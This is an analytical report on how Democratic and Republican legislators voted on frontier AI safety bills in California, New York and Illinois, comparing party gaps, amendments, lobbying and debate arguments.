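Whether the party gap in the Assembly grew depends on how we treat abstentions. If we include members who abstained, the gap rose from 62 points on SB 1047 to 72 on SB 53. If we count only members who voted aye or no, it fell from 69 to 64. Since both measures are reasonable, the safest reading is that the gap was wide in both years and did not clearly grow.

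Gallagher led the Assembly Republicans in 2024, and Flora succeeded him soon after the SB 53 vote. Neither man voted on either bill. Leaders who wanted to make opposition a test of party loyalty would probably have voted no themselves.

### Other bills on the same days

A gap of 62 or 72 points is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the parties usually vote. A few of the many other votes in the journals from the same two sessions give a sense of how much the gap varies.

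| Session | Bill | Vote | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 942, detecting AI-made content | 73–0 | 5 |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | 48–16 | 62 |
| August 2024 | SB 707, solid waste | 61–11 | 91 |
| September 2025 | SB 451, gambling | 79–0 | −2 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | 59–7 | 72 |
| September 2025 | AB 45, privacy | 61–12 | 82 |
| September 2025 | SB 57, electricity | 57–18 | 88 |

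The frontier bills were partisan by these standards, but somewhat less so than the other contested bills in the table. The difference came mainly from Democrats who did not support SB 1047 in 2024 and Republicans who did not oppose SB 53 in 2025. More Republicans abstained on SB 53 than voted against it, whereas 18 of the 20 Republicans voted against the electricity bill and one abstained.

These bills are a handful chosen from a long list. They show that the frontier votes were not unusually partisan, but they cannot establish a precise average. The abstentions are more informative. A Republican who thought SB 53 was typical Democratic overreach could have voted no at little risk, as most of the caucus did on the electricity bill.

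### The Senate's change on SB 53

The Senate's votes on SB 53 appear to show a dramatic change of mind. On 28 May 2025, senators passed the bill 37–0. All ten Republicans voted aye, as did 27 of the 30 Democrats, so Republicans supported the bill at a higher rate:

party gap = 100 × (27 ÷ 30 − 10 ÷ 10) = −10 points

In September the concurrence vote was 29–8. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives the total without names, and it has no party breakdown. The eight were very probably Republicans, because no Democrat in the Assembly had voted against the same text the night before. If so, at most two of the ten Republicans can have voted aye, which leaves three possibilities:

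| Republican ayes | Democratic ayes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 29 of 30 | 97 |
| 1 of 10 | 28 of 30 | 83 |
| 2 of 10 | 27 of 30 | 70 |

Even if one of the eight was a Democrat, the gap was at least 57 points. Republican support in the Senate fell from 100 percent in May to between zero and 20 percent, close to the 20 percent in the Assembly.

The bill changed so much between the two votes that it was effectively a different bill, so the change in at least eight Republican senators' votes does not mean they changed their minds about frontier safety.

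### What was in the bill in May

The May version of SB 53 mainly began planning for CalCompute, the public computing cluster for research, and protected employees who reported severe dangers from AI models. It did not require developers to publish a safety framework, issue reports on new models or notify the state of critical incidents. A senator could therefore support the bill in May and oppose the final version in September without inconsistency.

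SB 53 already contained the transparency act when it was before the Assembly's privacy committee in July, although the Senate's analysis attributes the act to the amendments of 5 September. According to LegiScan, Wiener amended the bill on 8 July, the first change since the Senate's vote.

According to successive summaries on Digital Democracy, a bill-tracking site run by the news organization CalMatters, amendments in early September dropped the act's outside audits. They also replaced a "safety and security protocol", which had to describe a company's testing "in specific detail", with a "frontier AI framework" that describes the company's approach more generally. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.

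The September changes included concessions, but they also required large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally. Overall, the final text was weaker than the July version but much stronger than the one the Senate had approved in May.

### Why Republican support fell

The timing of the committee votes suggests that the new duties were the main cause.

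| Date in 2025 | Committee | Vote | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization | 13–0, 2 not voting | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary | 13–0 | Same |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations | 6–0, 1 not voting | Same |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary | 12–0 | Same |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy | No noes, 5 or 6 not voting | Safety duties added, with audits |
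| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations | 11–1, 3 not voting | Safety duties, with audits removed |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy | 12–1, 2 not voting | Final text |

Before Wiener added the duties, the bill was uncontroversial. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three Republicans among the senators who approved it in March: Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, Suzette Valladares and Brian Jones, then the Senate Republican leader. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, which is reserved for measures expected to face no opposition. On 1 July, every member of the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted for it.

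The next vote, in the Assembly's privacy committee, was the first on the new duties, and about a third of the committee did not vote. The first recorded vote against the bill came on 29 August, and the California Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) records another on 11 September. The published totals for these votes do not show the party of the members who did not vote, so the committee record is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

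Nobody on the privacy committee voted against the July text of SB 53, although it was the strictest version of the bill. Legislators openly opposed the bill only after Wiener had begun to remove the parts that companies disliked. If the text were all that mattered, there should have been more noes at first and fewer later. Legislators may have been waiting to see how the bill would change, or they may have paid little attention until trade groups lobbied them on it.

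SB 1047's path through the Senate supports that suspicion. Between May and August 2024, the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine, even though Wiener weakened the bill during that time. More senators probably took a side as the bill became famous and moved closer to the governor's decision.

On SB 1047, ayes in the Senate fell by three between May and the concurrence vote, from 32 to 29. On SB 53 they fell by eight, from 37 to 29. If late attention typically reduces support for a controversial bill by about as much as it fell on SB 1047, it explains less than half of the drop on SB 53. Two bills are too few to establish what is typical, but the comparison suggests that the new duties caused most of the drop on SB 53.

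### The end of the session

The timing of the final votes is a weaker explanation. The Assembly took up SB 53 after 10 p.m. on the last scheduled night of the session, and the Senate concurred on 13 September. Legislators vote on dozens of bills at the end of a session, and the minority party sometimes objects to the haste.

But Republicans kept voting for other bills that night. All 20 in the Assembly supported the gambling bill just before SB 53 and, after midnight, an omnibus consumer affairs bill. The final text of SB 53 had also been available for a week.

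Assembly Republicans also did not try to block the vote on procedural grounds. Earlier that day, Flora had refused unanimous consent when Democrats wanted to take up two budget bills out of order, which forced a vote on the question. The Assembly also took up SB 53 out of order by unanimous consent, to which any Republican could have objected.

The setting may still have affected individual members. Members who had not followed the bill and had to decide quickly might have relied on their party's usual view of regulation. That would help explain the nine Republican abstentions in the Assembly, but not why at least seven Republican senators apparently switched from aye to no.

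### Signals from Washington

National politics could also have turned Republicans against SB 53. Party leaders in Washington argued throughout June 2025 that states should not regulate AI, and a state senator who had ignored the subject in May might have adopted that view by September.

The dates make this less likely to be the main cause. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved SB 53 unanimously on 1 July, the same day the US Senate removed the federal moratorium after weeks of debate. Cruz's best-known attack on California's influence over AI policy came a few days after the state Senate's concurrence vote. The White House draft that criticized SB 53 by name leaked two months later, and the executive order followed in December.

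The Assembly Republicans' votes are further evidence against a strong national signal. Dixon and Sanchez opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, and four of their colleagues stopped voting no. A message from Washington could have influenced some senators, but it evidently did not produce a common position among California Republicans.

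## How New York's parties voted on the RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. It was stricter than SB 53 because it banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Half of the Republicans in the New York Assembly and nearly all of those in the Senate voted for it, even though Republicans should have liked it less than SB 53 if they judged frontier bills by their text alone.

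### Sponsors from both parties

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who later ran for Congress, introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the Senate version three weeks later. In May, Kristen Gonzalez, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's technology committee, included it in a package of AI bills. According to a release on the New York State Senate website, she announced the package with five other senators, all Democrats.

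Five Republicans signed on as sponsors of the RAISE Act. In the Senate, BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists 15 Democrats and two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. (PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* mislabels Jamaal Bailey, a Democrat, as a third Republican.) In the Assembly, BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) lists 45 Democrats and three Republicans: Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Michael Tannousis.

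The Republican cosponsors, Brown and Tannousis, joined after many Democrats had. An early copy of the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* names 17 cosponsors, none of them Republican. Brown and Tannousis appear slightly further down the list in FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025), which tracks the bill up to a committee step on 29 May. They had therefore signed on by then, about two weeks before the floor vote.

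Sponsorship still leaned heavily Democratic. About 44 percent of Assembly Democrats sponsored the bill, compared with 6 percent of Assembly Republicans. California's two frontier bills, by contrast, had no Republican sponsors.

### The votes of 12 June

The Senate voted first and passed the bill 58–1, which IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* called "near-unanimous". The Assembly passed the Senate's bill 119–22 later that day. The party breakdown comes from *RTFB the RAISE Act* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a detailed reading of the bill by a supporter. Its Senate figures add up to the official total.

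| Chamber | Total | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 58–1, 4 not voting | 37 aye, 1 no, 3 not voting | 21 aye, 1 not voting | −5 |
| Assembly | 119–22, 9 not voting | 95 aye, 8 not voting | 24 aye, 22 no, 1 not voting | 41 |

Democrats held 103 of the Assembly's 150 seats and Republicans held 47, so the gap there was:

party gap = 100 × (95 ÷ 103 − 24 ÷ 47) = 41 points

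That gap is substantial but smaller than those in California's Assembly, which were 62 points on SB 1047 and 72 points on SB 53. The difference comes almost entirely from Republicans. Assembly Democrats in both states supported the RAISE Act and SB 53 at the same rate, 92 percent, while Republican support was 51 percent in New York and 20 percent in California.

The negative gap in the Senate means very little, since three Democrats and one Republican missed the vote and only one Democrat voted no. Mowshowitz does not name that Democrat or the 22 Assembly Republicans who opposed the bill.

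### Why Assembly Republicans split

Assembly Republicans split on the bill, while Senate Republicans did not. Because both chambers voted on the same text on the same day, the difference must come from the members themselves or from how each chamber handled the bill, rather than from the bill's content or a change in national politics.

The two chambers handled the bill differently. The Assembly's science and technology committee had it from March, received an amended version in May and sent it to another committee on 29 May. In the Senate, the bill stayed in Gonzalez's committee until 12 June, the last day of the Senate's session. According to PRIA's history, the Senate moved it to the Rules Committee that day, the committee approved it 20–0, and the full Senate then passed it. Assembly Republicans had more opportunities than Senate Republicans to study the bill and hear objections. The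 Assembly also debated it on the floor, where opponents could try to persuade undecided colleagues.

Some of those objections came from industry. Mowshowitz reports that Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called members. A representative of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz correctly replied that the bill's spending threshold exempted all of those start-ups, but a Republican who had not read the bill closely might have found the warning convincing. There is no evidence that lobbyists concentrated on the Assembly, so lobbying explains the opposition there better than it explains the difference between the chambers.

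The even split shows that Assembly Republican leaders did not enforce a party position. If they had enforced opposition to the bill, far fewer than 24 Republicans would have voted for it.

### What a 58–1 vote means in the New York Senate

Lopsided votes are normal in the New York Senate. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025) is the official transcript of the session in which senators passed the RAISE Act with one vote against. Excerpts covering 68 other bills show that 34 passed with no votes against and 17 with one, so three-quarters faced no more opposition than the RAISE Act. The sample isn't random, but it is large enough to show that a single no vote was not unusual.

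The Rules Committee sent the RAISE Act to the floor in a batch of more than 50 bills, some of which dealt with a single person or town. One let the city of Binghamton offer a retirement plan to a particular firefighter. After each vote, the secretary announced the total and read out only the names of senators who had voted no, so a senator who voted with the majority attracted no attention.

A lone no vote also often reflects a legislator's personal reasons. Senator Monica Martinez, a Democrat, cast the only vote against each of four alcohol regulation bills that day. The Democrat who opposed the RAISE Act may have had personal reasons too.

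But Senate Republicans opposed some bills, and those are a better comparison than the overall average. The party gaps in this table assume that the same 38 Democrats and 21 Republicans took part in each vote, which fits the totals.

| Bill, 12 June 2025 | Vote | Republican noes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family leave after a stillbirth | 59–0 | 0 | −3 |
| RAISE Act | 58–1 | 0 | −5 |
| Five-year ban on using sewage sludge as farm fertilizer | 48–11 | 10 | 40 |
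| Speed limiters in the cars of reckless drivers | 44–15 | 15 | 65 |
| Limits on making departing workers repay training costs | 38–21 | 21 | 93 |

The speed-limiter bill is an especially useful comparison because Gounardes sponsored it too. On the same day, fifteen Republicans voted against one of his bills and none voted against the other, so they were not opposing his bills because he sponsored them or supporting them out of courtesy.

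Like the RAISE Act, the bill on training costs regulated business, and every Republican who voted on it was opposed, including Borrello, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. He told the Senate that his own business paid to train lifeguards and security guards, and that the bill would discourage employers from doing so. He evidently did not object to regulating AI developers, only to a rule that affected employers like him. This fits a narrower version of the ideology explanation, in which Republicans resist regulation most when the costs fall on businesses they know. The RAISE Act would have applied to a handful of very large companies, none based in New York.

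AI bills in general also passed the Senate easily. On the same day, it passed a bill by Gounardes that would have required data on the origin of AI-generated content, but the Assembly ran out of time to vote on it, according to TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. The Senate also passed a broader bill by Gonzalez on how companies develop and use AI systems. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025) records 51 ayes for it in an undated Senate vote. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least ten ayes came from Republicans.

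Senate Republicans were thus fairly relaxed about AI regulation. Their support for the RAISE Act is weak evidence that they worried about catastrophic risk, but much better evidence that in June 2025 they didn't see frontier safety as a Democratic cause to resist. The Assembly vote is stronger evidence of conviction, because 24 Republicans there voted aye despite organized opposition.

### How Hochul changed the bill

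After the votes, the bill's fate depended on Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat. Once the legislature formally delivers a bill, a New York governor has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on it, or 30 days if the legislature is out of session. But the legislature can wait months before delivering a bill, which leaves time for negotiation. According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), the legislature delivered the RAISE Act on 9 December, almost six months after passing it.

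During those months, Newsom signed SB 53 in California. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul received the RAISE Act. She signed the act on 19 December, on the understanding that the legislature would replace its text in the new year. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office called the signing a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

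The replacement dropped the release ban and took its main definitions almost word for word from SB 53. Several less prominent changes also favored developers:

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Company must report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Generally no duty to report | Generally no duty to report |
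| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests | No such duty | No such duty |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

The change to incident reports may matter more than the cut in penalties. The June text required developers to report theft of a model, failure of its safety controls or unauthorized use if the incident showed that critical harm had become more likely. The amended text, like SB 53, requires reports of most incidents only after someone has died or been injured, so the state will hear about fewer near misses.

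The amended act is still tougher than SB 53 in some ways besides its shorter reporting deadline. Large developers must file a statement with the new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. Privately held developers must list every owner with a stake of at least 5 percent. Large developers share the cost of running the office. It will publish a yearly report on safety incidents from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law.

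The bill had already passed with Republican help, so Republican opposition did not cause these changes. It received 58 votes in the Senate and 119 in the Assembly in June, which would have been enough to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and Democrats alone supplied only 37 and 95 votes. But New York legislators rarely override a governor, and the sponsors settled for a weaker law. As in California, a Democratic governor had more influence over the strength of the law than the Republican minority did.

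### The 2026 vote on the amendment

The legislature made Hochul's changes in early 2026 through a chapter amendment, A 9449 in the Assembly and S 8828 in the Senate. This was New York's first vote on frontier AI legislation after Executive Order 14365, so it might seem a good test of whether Trump had turned the state's Republicans against such laws.

The Senate's votes did not visibly shift. PRIA's *New York S 8828* gives a combined total of 77 ayes and one no for the bill's roll calls, so at most one Republican senator voted no. PRIA's combined total for the original act was almost the same, at 78–1 (20–0 in committee and 58–1 on the floor). If the 2026 total also includes about 20 committee votes, about 57 senators voted aye on the floor, and at least 16 of them must have been Republicans because there were too few Democrats to account for the rest.

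The Assembly would be a better place to look for changed votes, since its Republicans were divided in June. PRIA's total is too small to include an Assembly vote, so it can't show whether the 22 Republicans who opposed the original act changed sides.

Even a full roll call would be hard to interpret, because rejecting the amendment would have let the stricter June text take effect in mid-March. A Republican who agreed with Trump that states should leave AI developers alone had as good a reason to vote for the amendment as one who liked SB 53's approach. The near-unanimous Senate vote therefore provides almost no evidence about the executive order's effect.

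The amendment had no cosponsors, but this is not a sign of Republican withdrawal, because no Democrat joined Gounardes on it either.

A bill that created new duties would be a fairer test. In its 2026 session the legislature passed such a bill, also by Gounardes and Bores, that would require companies to disclose information about their AI training data, according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). But that bill is about transparency in general, not catastrophic risk. Among the states that have enacted frontier laws, only Illinois held its floor votes on new frontier duties after Trump signed the order.

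## Votes in Illinois and other Democratic-led states without major labs

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, five months after President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The bill was stricter than the California and New York laws because it required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Most Republicans in both chambers voted for it, which they probably would not have done if the order had turned state Republicans against frontier bills or if they judged such bills by their burden on companies.

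Legislators in Connecticut (SB 5) and Massachusetts (S 2630), which also have Democratic trifectas and no leading lab, have considered bills on frontier developers. Illinois matters most for judging whether party affects votes, because its legislators voted on the strictest of the three enacted laws at a time when Republicans had the most reason to object.

### The votes on SB 315

Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House. The floor totals come from LegiScan. The Republican figures for those two votes are the lowest possible given those totals.

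| Date in 2026 | Body | Total | Republican ayes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Senate Executive Committee, on the second amendment | 13–0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate | 52–5, 2 not voting | At least 12 of 19 | At most 37 |
| 26 May | House Executive Committee | 12–0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 27 May | House | 110–0, 8 not voting | At least 32 of 40 | At most 20 |

The Senate total does not name the five senators who voted no or give their party. But even if all 40 Democrats voted aye, the other 12 ayes must have come from Republicans. In that case the five noes and the two senators who did not vote were all Republicans, and the gap was as wide as it could have been:

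party gap = 100 × (40 ÷ 40 − 12 ÷ 19) = 37 points

If Republicans cast all five no votes and the two absent senators were Democrats, the gap was 21 points. It was even smaller if any Democrat voted no.

By the same reasoning, Republican support in the House was at least 80 percent, compared with 51 percent in the New York Assembly on the RAISE Act and 20 percent in the California Assembly on SB 53.

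The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Committee Vote* (2026) lists four Republicans among the 13 ayes: Neil Anderson, Sue Rezin, Jil Tracy and John Curran, the Senate Republican leader. In the House, the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026) lists John Cabello, C.D. Davidsmeyer, Norine Hammond and Brad Stephens.

On the day the Illinois Senate passed SB 315, it also passed SB 343 by 34–21. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Vote* (2026) shows that at least 11 of the 19 Republicans voted no on SB 343, including Curran, Rezin and four others who also became sponsors of SB 315. One bill is too few to establish how often Republicans vote no, but these senators were willing to oppose the majority that day.

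On 25 May, House members voted 66–29 to suspend a rule on advance notice of committee hearings, which let the Executive Committee take up SB 315 the next morning. The 29 no votes probably came from Republicans, since the minority party has the most to lose when the majority shortens the notice period. Two days later, no House member voted against the bill.

### Republican sponsors

Eleven Republicans sponsored SB 315, compared with five for the RAISE Act and none for either California bill. The three in the House were Hammond, Jeff Keicher and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader. All three became sponsors on 27 May, the day of the House vote.

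In the Senate, only Rezin signed before the floor vote. She joined on 20 May, the day the Executive Committee approved the second amendment. Curran followed on 27 May, Chris Balkema and Darby Hills on 28 May, Li Arellano, Donald DeWitte and Sally Turner on 29 May, and Erica Harriss on 30 May.

Signing on to a bill that has already passed the senators' own chamber takes little courage, but it suggests that these senators expected some credit for it, or at least no punishment. A Republican who feared a primary opponent or a call from the White House could have voted for the bill without signing on.

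Sponsorship in the House leaned much further toward Democrats than the vote did. Fifty-six of the 78 House Democrats (72 percent) sponsored the bill, compared with 8 percent of House Republicans. In the Senate, 60 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans sponsored it.

### How SB 315 overtook an earlier bill

The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Grayslake, had already filed SB 3312, a frontier bill with the same name, on 3 February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), it would have required safety frameworks and incident reports, as SB 315 later did. It also called for ILCompute, a counterpart to California's CalCompute. The bill's synopsis mentions no outside audits.

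SB 3312 gained ten cosponsors, all Democrats, but never left committee. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times and on 22 May sent it back to the Assignments Committee, which controls the flow of bills. By then the Senate had passed SB 315.

SB 315 had a procedural advantage. The Illinois Constitution requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days. The original SB 315, Senate President Don Harmon's minor bill on predatory loans, had completed two of its three Senate readings by March 2025 and then sat unused for a year. On 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The new bill therefore needed only one more Senate reading, and both chambers passed it within 16 days.

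This explains the speed better than the choice. Edly-Allen had three months to advance SB 3312 through the ordinary process, so something else probably changed in May. Democratic leaders had decided to move a package of eight AI bills, which they announced on 13 May. Harmon's placeholder became the frontier bill in that package, and House Speaker Emanuel Welch was its first House sponsor. OpenAI, which had backed a weaker Illinois bill in April, also supported SB 315.

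Sponsor lists can mislead readers about party support. Judged by their sponsors, SB 3312 looks like a Democratic cause and SB 315 a bipartisan one, although the same senator wrote both and most of their content is the same. Republicans had little reason to sponsor SB 3312 because it wasn't advancing.

### How the audit requirement survived

Both earlier states had removed audits from their frontier bills. (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, but the amended RAISE Act does not require any.) In Illinois, audits again became the main point of dispute.

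At the committee hearing on 13 May, Curran objected that the bill did not say who could be an auditor. He saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Capitol News Illinois). This was a drafting problem that a sponsor could fix with a better clause. The committee recommended the bill's first amendment 13–0 the same day.

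Edly-Allen then filed three more amendments between 19 and 21 May. They specified who could carry out an audit, what it had to cover and how auditors would protect a company's confidential information. They also

- moved the deadline for compliance from 2027 to 2028,
- added requirements to the safety framework,
- required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and
- clarified that the bill created no civil liability.

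Schweikert reports that the changes drew on requests and recommendations from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project and Anthropic, but does not say who asked for which. The rules on auditors respond most directly to Curran. The enacted law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

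The delay also made the requirement easier to accept. MultiState noted that it left about a year and a half to train auditors and build the organizations that would employ them. Lawyers' summaries differ on when some of the other duties begin. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) puts the start of whistleblower protection in 2028, a year later than Davis Wright Tremaine does.

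Despite the amendments, Ninia Linero of TechNet told the committee on 20 May that private auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. This objection is stronger than Curran's because no amendment to an Illinois bill can create an established auditing profession, and the delay only gives such a profession time to develop.

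The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, also opposed the requirement. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, although the revenue threshold exempts such companies. Kudon replied that $500 million would seem small as the industry grew, and that companies building on other developers' models might meet the computing threshold. Both could happen eventually, but start-ups would still be exempt while they were small.

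He also complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. Uniform rules were the main benefit companies hoped to get from state laws. The bill still gave them some uniformity because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, it reserved AI regulation to the state, which kept cities and counties from adding their own rules.

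OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers most directly affected, both testified in favor of SB 315, and CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that they supported the bill throughout. On the day the House voted, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. An Illinois Republican who opposed SB 315 on behalf of business would have been opposing a bill that two of the leading AI companies wanted. In California in 2025, by contrast, most of the organized industry opposed SB 53 when legislators removed audits from it.

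### Why Republican support was higher than in California

A bill's strictness does not explain how Republicans voted across the three states. Republican support was lowest in the California Assembly for SB 53, which was the mildest bill when legislators voted on it. The Illinois bill was stricter and got far more Republican support. If Republicans in the two states weigh regulation in roughly the same way, something other than the bills' text must explain the difference.

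Company support is the most plausible explanation for Republican support in Illinois. It removes the argument that usually unites Republicans against a regulation, and it was stronger in Illinois than in California. The amendments probably helped too, since Senate Republicans could point to changes they had asked for. These two explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic and the Republicans both contributed to the same amendments.

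Lawmakers also agreed partly because the bill's sponsors had already left out provisions that might have divided the chamber. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the bill reflected steps that lawmakers "believed were politically achievable." He called the requirements modest for technology of this scale and worried that they could become the long-term norm.

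Trump's executive order evidently did not prevent that agreement, but the White House's position was also less clear in May than in December. Around the time of the Senate vote, Trump was considering a second order, on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials. By early July he had issued an order that set up a voluntary federal program for frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois Republicans who supported safety reporting could reasonably have thought they disagreed with the president about which government should receive the reports, rather than about whether the reports were worthwhile.

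### Republican votes under a large Democratic majority

Illinois Democrats had 10 more seats than they needed to pass a bill in the Senate and 18 more in the House, so Republicans could vote aye without affecting the result. The 110–0 House vote is therefore weaker evidence of Republican support than it appears.

The behavior of the Republican leaders is stronger evidence that frontier safety had not become a test of party loyalty for Illinois Republicans, even after the administration had spent months attacking state AI laws. Curran and McCombie added their names to the bill when they could have just voted aye. Leaders who wanted to make the bill a partisan issue would have encouraged their members to vote no. Instead Curran raised a specific objection, his caucus obtained changes, and he became one of the chief cosponsors, as legislators do with an ordinary bill they want to improve.

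Unlike Republican leaders in Utah and Tennessee, Curran and McCombie did not control their chambers. White House pressure on Illinois Republicans would have been wasted, because Democrats decided which bills came to the floor. The two leaders therefore never had to choose between a frontier AI bill and the president's wishes when their choice would have decided the outcome.

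## What legislators said about catastrophic risk in debate

Roll calls record how legislators voted but not why. A Republican who thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction and one who fears them but dislikes the bill can both vote no. Readers can distinguish these views from what members say in debate, but only for the few who speak.

This comparison uses a small sample of 14 speeches or exchanges by 11 legislators, three Democrats and eight Republicans. Nine of the 14 come from two hearings of the California Assembly's privacy committee. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) is a transcript of the 18 June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) covers the 11 September 2025 hearing on SB 53.

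The other five are short quotations in news reports. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quoted Devon Mathis on the Assembly floor, and UPR quoted Doug Fiefia on the Utah House floor. The remaining three are the committee remarks by Tanya Storer in Nebraska, Ken Yager in Tennessee and John Curran in Illinois.

With so few speakers, the sample can show which arguments members of each party were willing to make, but not how common those arguments were. Three of the eight Republicans sponsored frontier bills, so the sample makes Republicans look friendlier to such bills than the party probably was. The sample has no speeches from New York, so it can't explain why Assembly Republicans there split on the RAISE Act.

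### Which party used which argument

| Argument | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty harm | Scott Wiener, September 2025: "some very large harms that could happen" | Diane Dixon, September 2025: "Those are horrific events" |
| Child safety | Wiener, September 2025: "that's catastrophic for that family" | Fiefia, February 2026: "This was preventable" |
| Lessons from earlier technology | Wiener, June 2024: "complete disaster on data privacy" | Joe Patterson, June 2024: "maybe we wouldn't have the same technological advancements" |
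| Harm to innovation | Jacqui Irwin, June 2024: "we have heard over and over again that this will stifle innovation" | Dixon, September 2025: "how do we know that we will not stifle innovation?" |
| Flight of business | Only to rebut it. Wiener, June 2024: "a little bit of a red herring" | No example |
| Federal responsibility | Wiener, September 2025: "I'm not holding my breath on that" | Patterson, June 2024, doubted that Congress was "ever going to get around to it" |
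| Competition with China | No example | No example |
| Distrust of large companies | Wiener, June 2024: "we don't know who's going to be running these companies tomorrow" | Mathis, August 2024: "We have to make sure they are going to be responsible players" |

Members of both parties used most of these arguments. Most surprisingly, nobody at the SB 53 hearing mentioned China, although it was one of the main arguments for preemption in Washington.

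Lobbyists, rather than state legislators, warned that companies would leave California. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber told the committee in June 2024 that a business might choose to develop AI in "states next door" that had no such rules. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, gave the same warning in her letter to Wiener two months later, so the argument was not confined to Republicans.

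None of the 11 compared AI with cars or seatbelts in debate. Daniel Didech, the Illinois House sponsor, compared SB 315 with car safety rules, but he did so at the signing ceremony. In California the most common comparison was with the internet, and both sides used it. Wiener said legislators had let social media "ride" and were now dealing with the damage. Patterson said that if California had regulated the early internet as heavily as it regulates now, the internet might not have developed as it did.

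### Republicans questioned the remedy more than the risk

None of the Republicans in the sample denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. At the June 2024 hearing, Josh Hoover told Wiener they would probably both agree that there were "certainly some inherent risks with AI". Patterson, then the committee's vice chair, said, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy," and added that something needed to happen. Both men voted against SB 1047 in August.

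Hoover asked the bill's opponents what a better balance would look like. A scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company said the state should enforce its laws against fraud, impersonation and cybercrime and leave "core science" alone, because AI models are fundamentally linear algebra. Wiener agreed that they are, but said developers were using linear algebra to build "models that are unbelievably powerful".

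Republicans elsewhere, including Governor Cox in Utah, later made the same distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its uses. Regulating uses makes sense for fraud, where a court can compensate the victim and deter the next offender. It's a weaker answer to a biological weapon, because punishing the culprit afterward does little for the people killed. Neither Hoover nor the witness explained how existing law would deal with that case.

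Patterson objected partly to the process. The committee had rewritten much of the bill shortly before the hearing, and he wanted time to hear from the companies it would affect. He also doubted Wiener's description of the bill as "light touch", saying nobody else had described it to him "quite that way".

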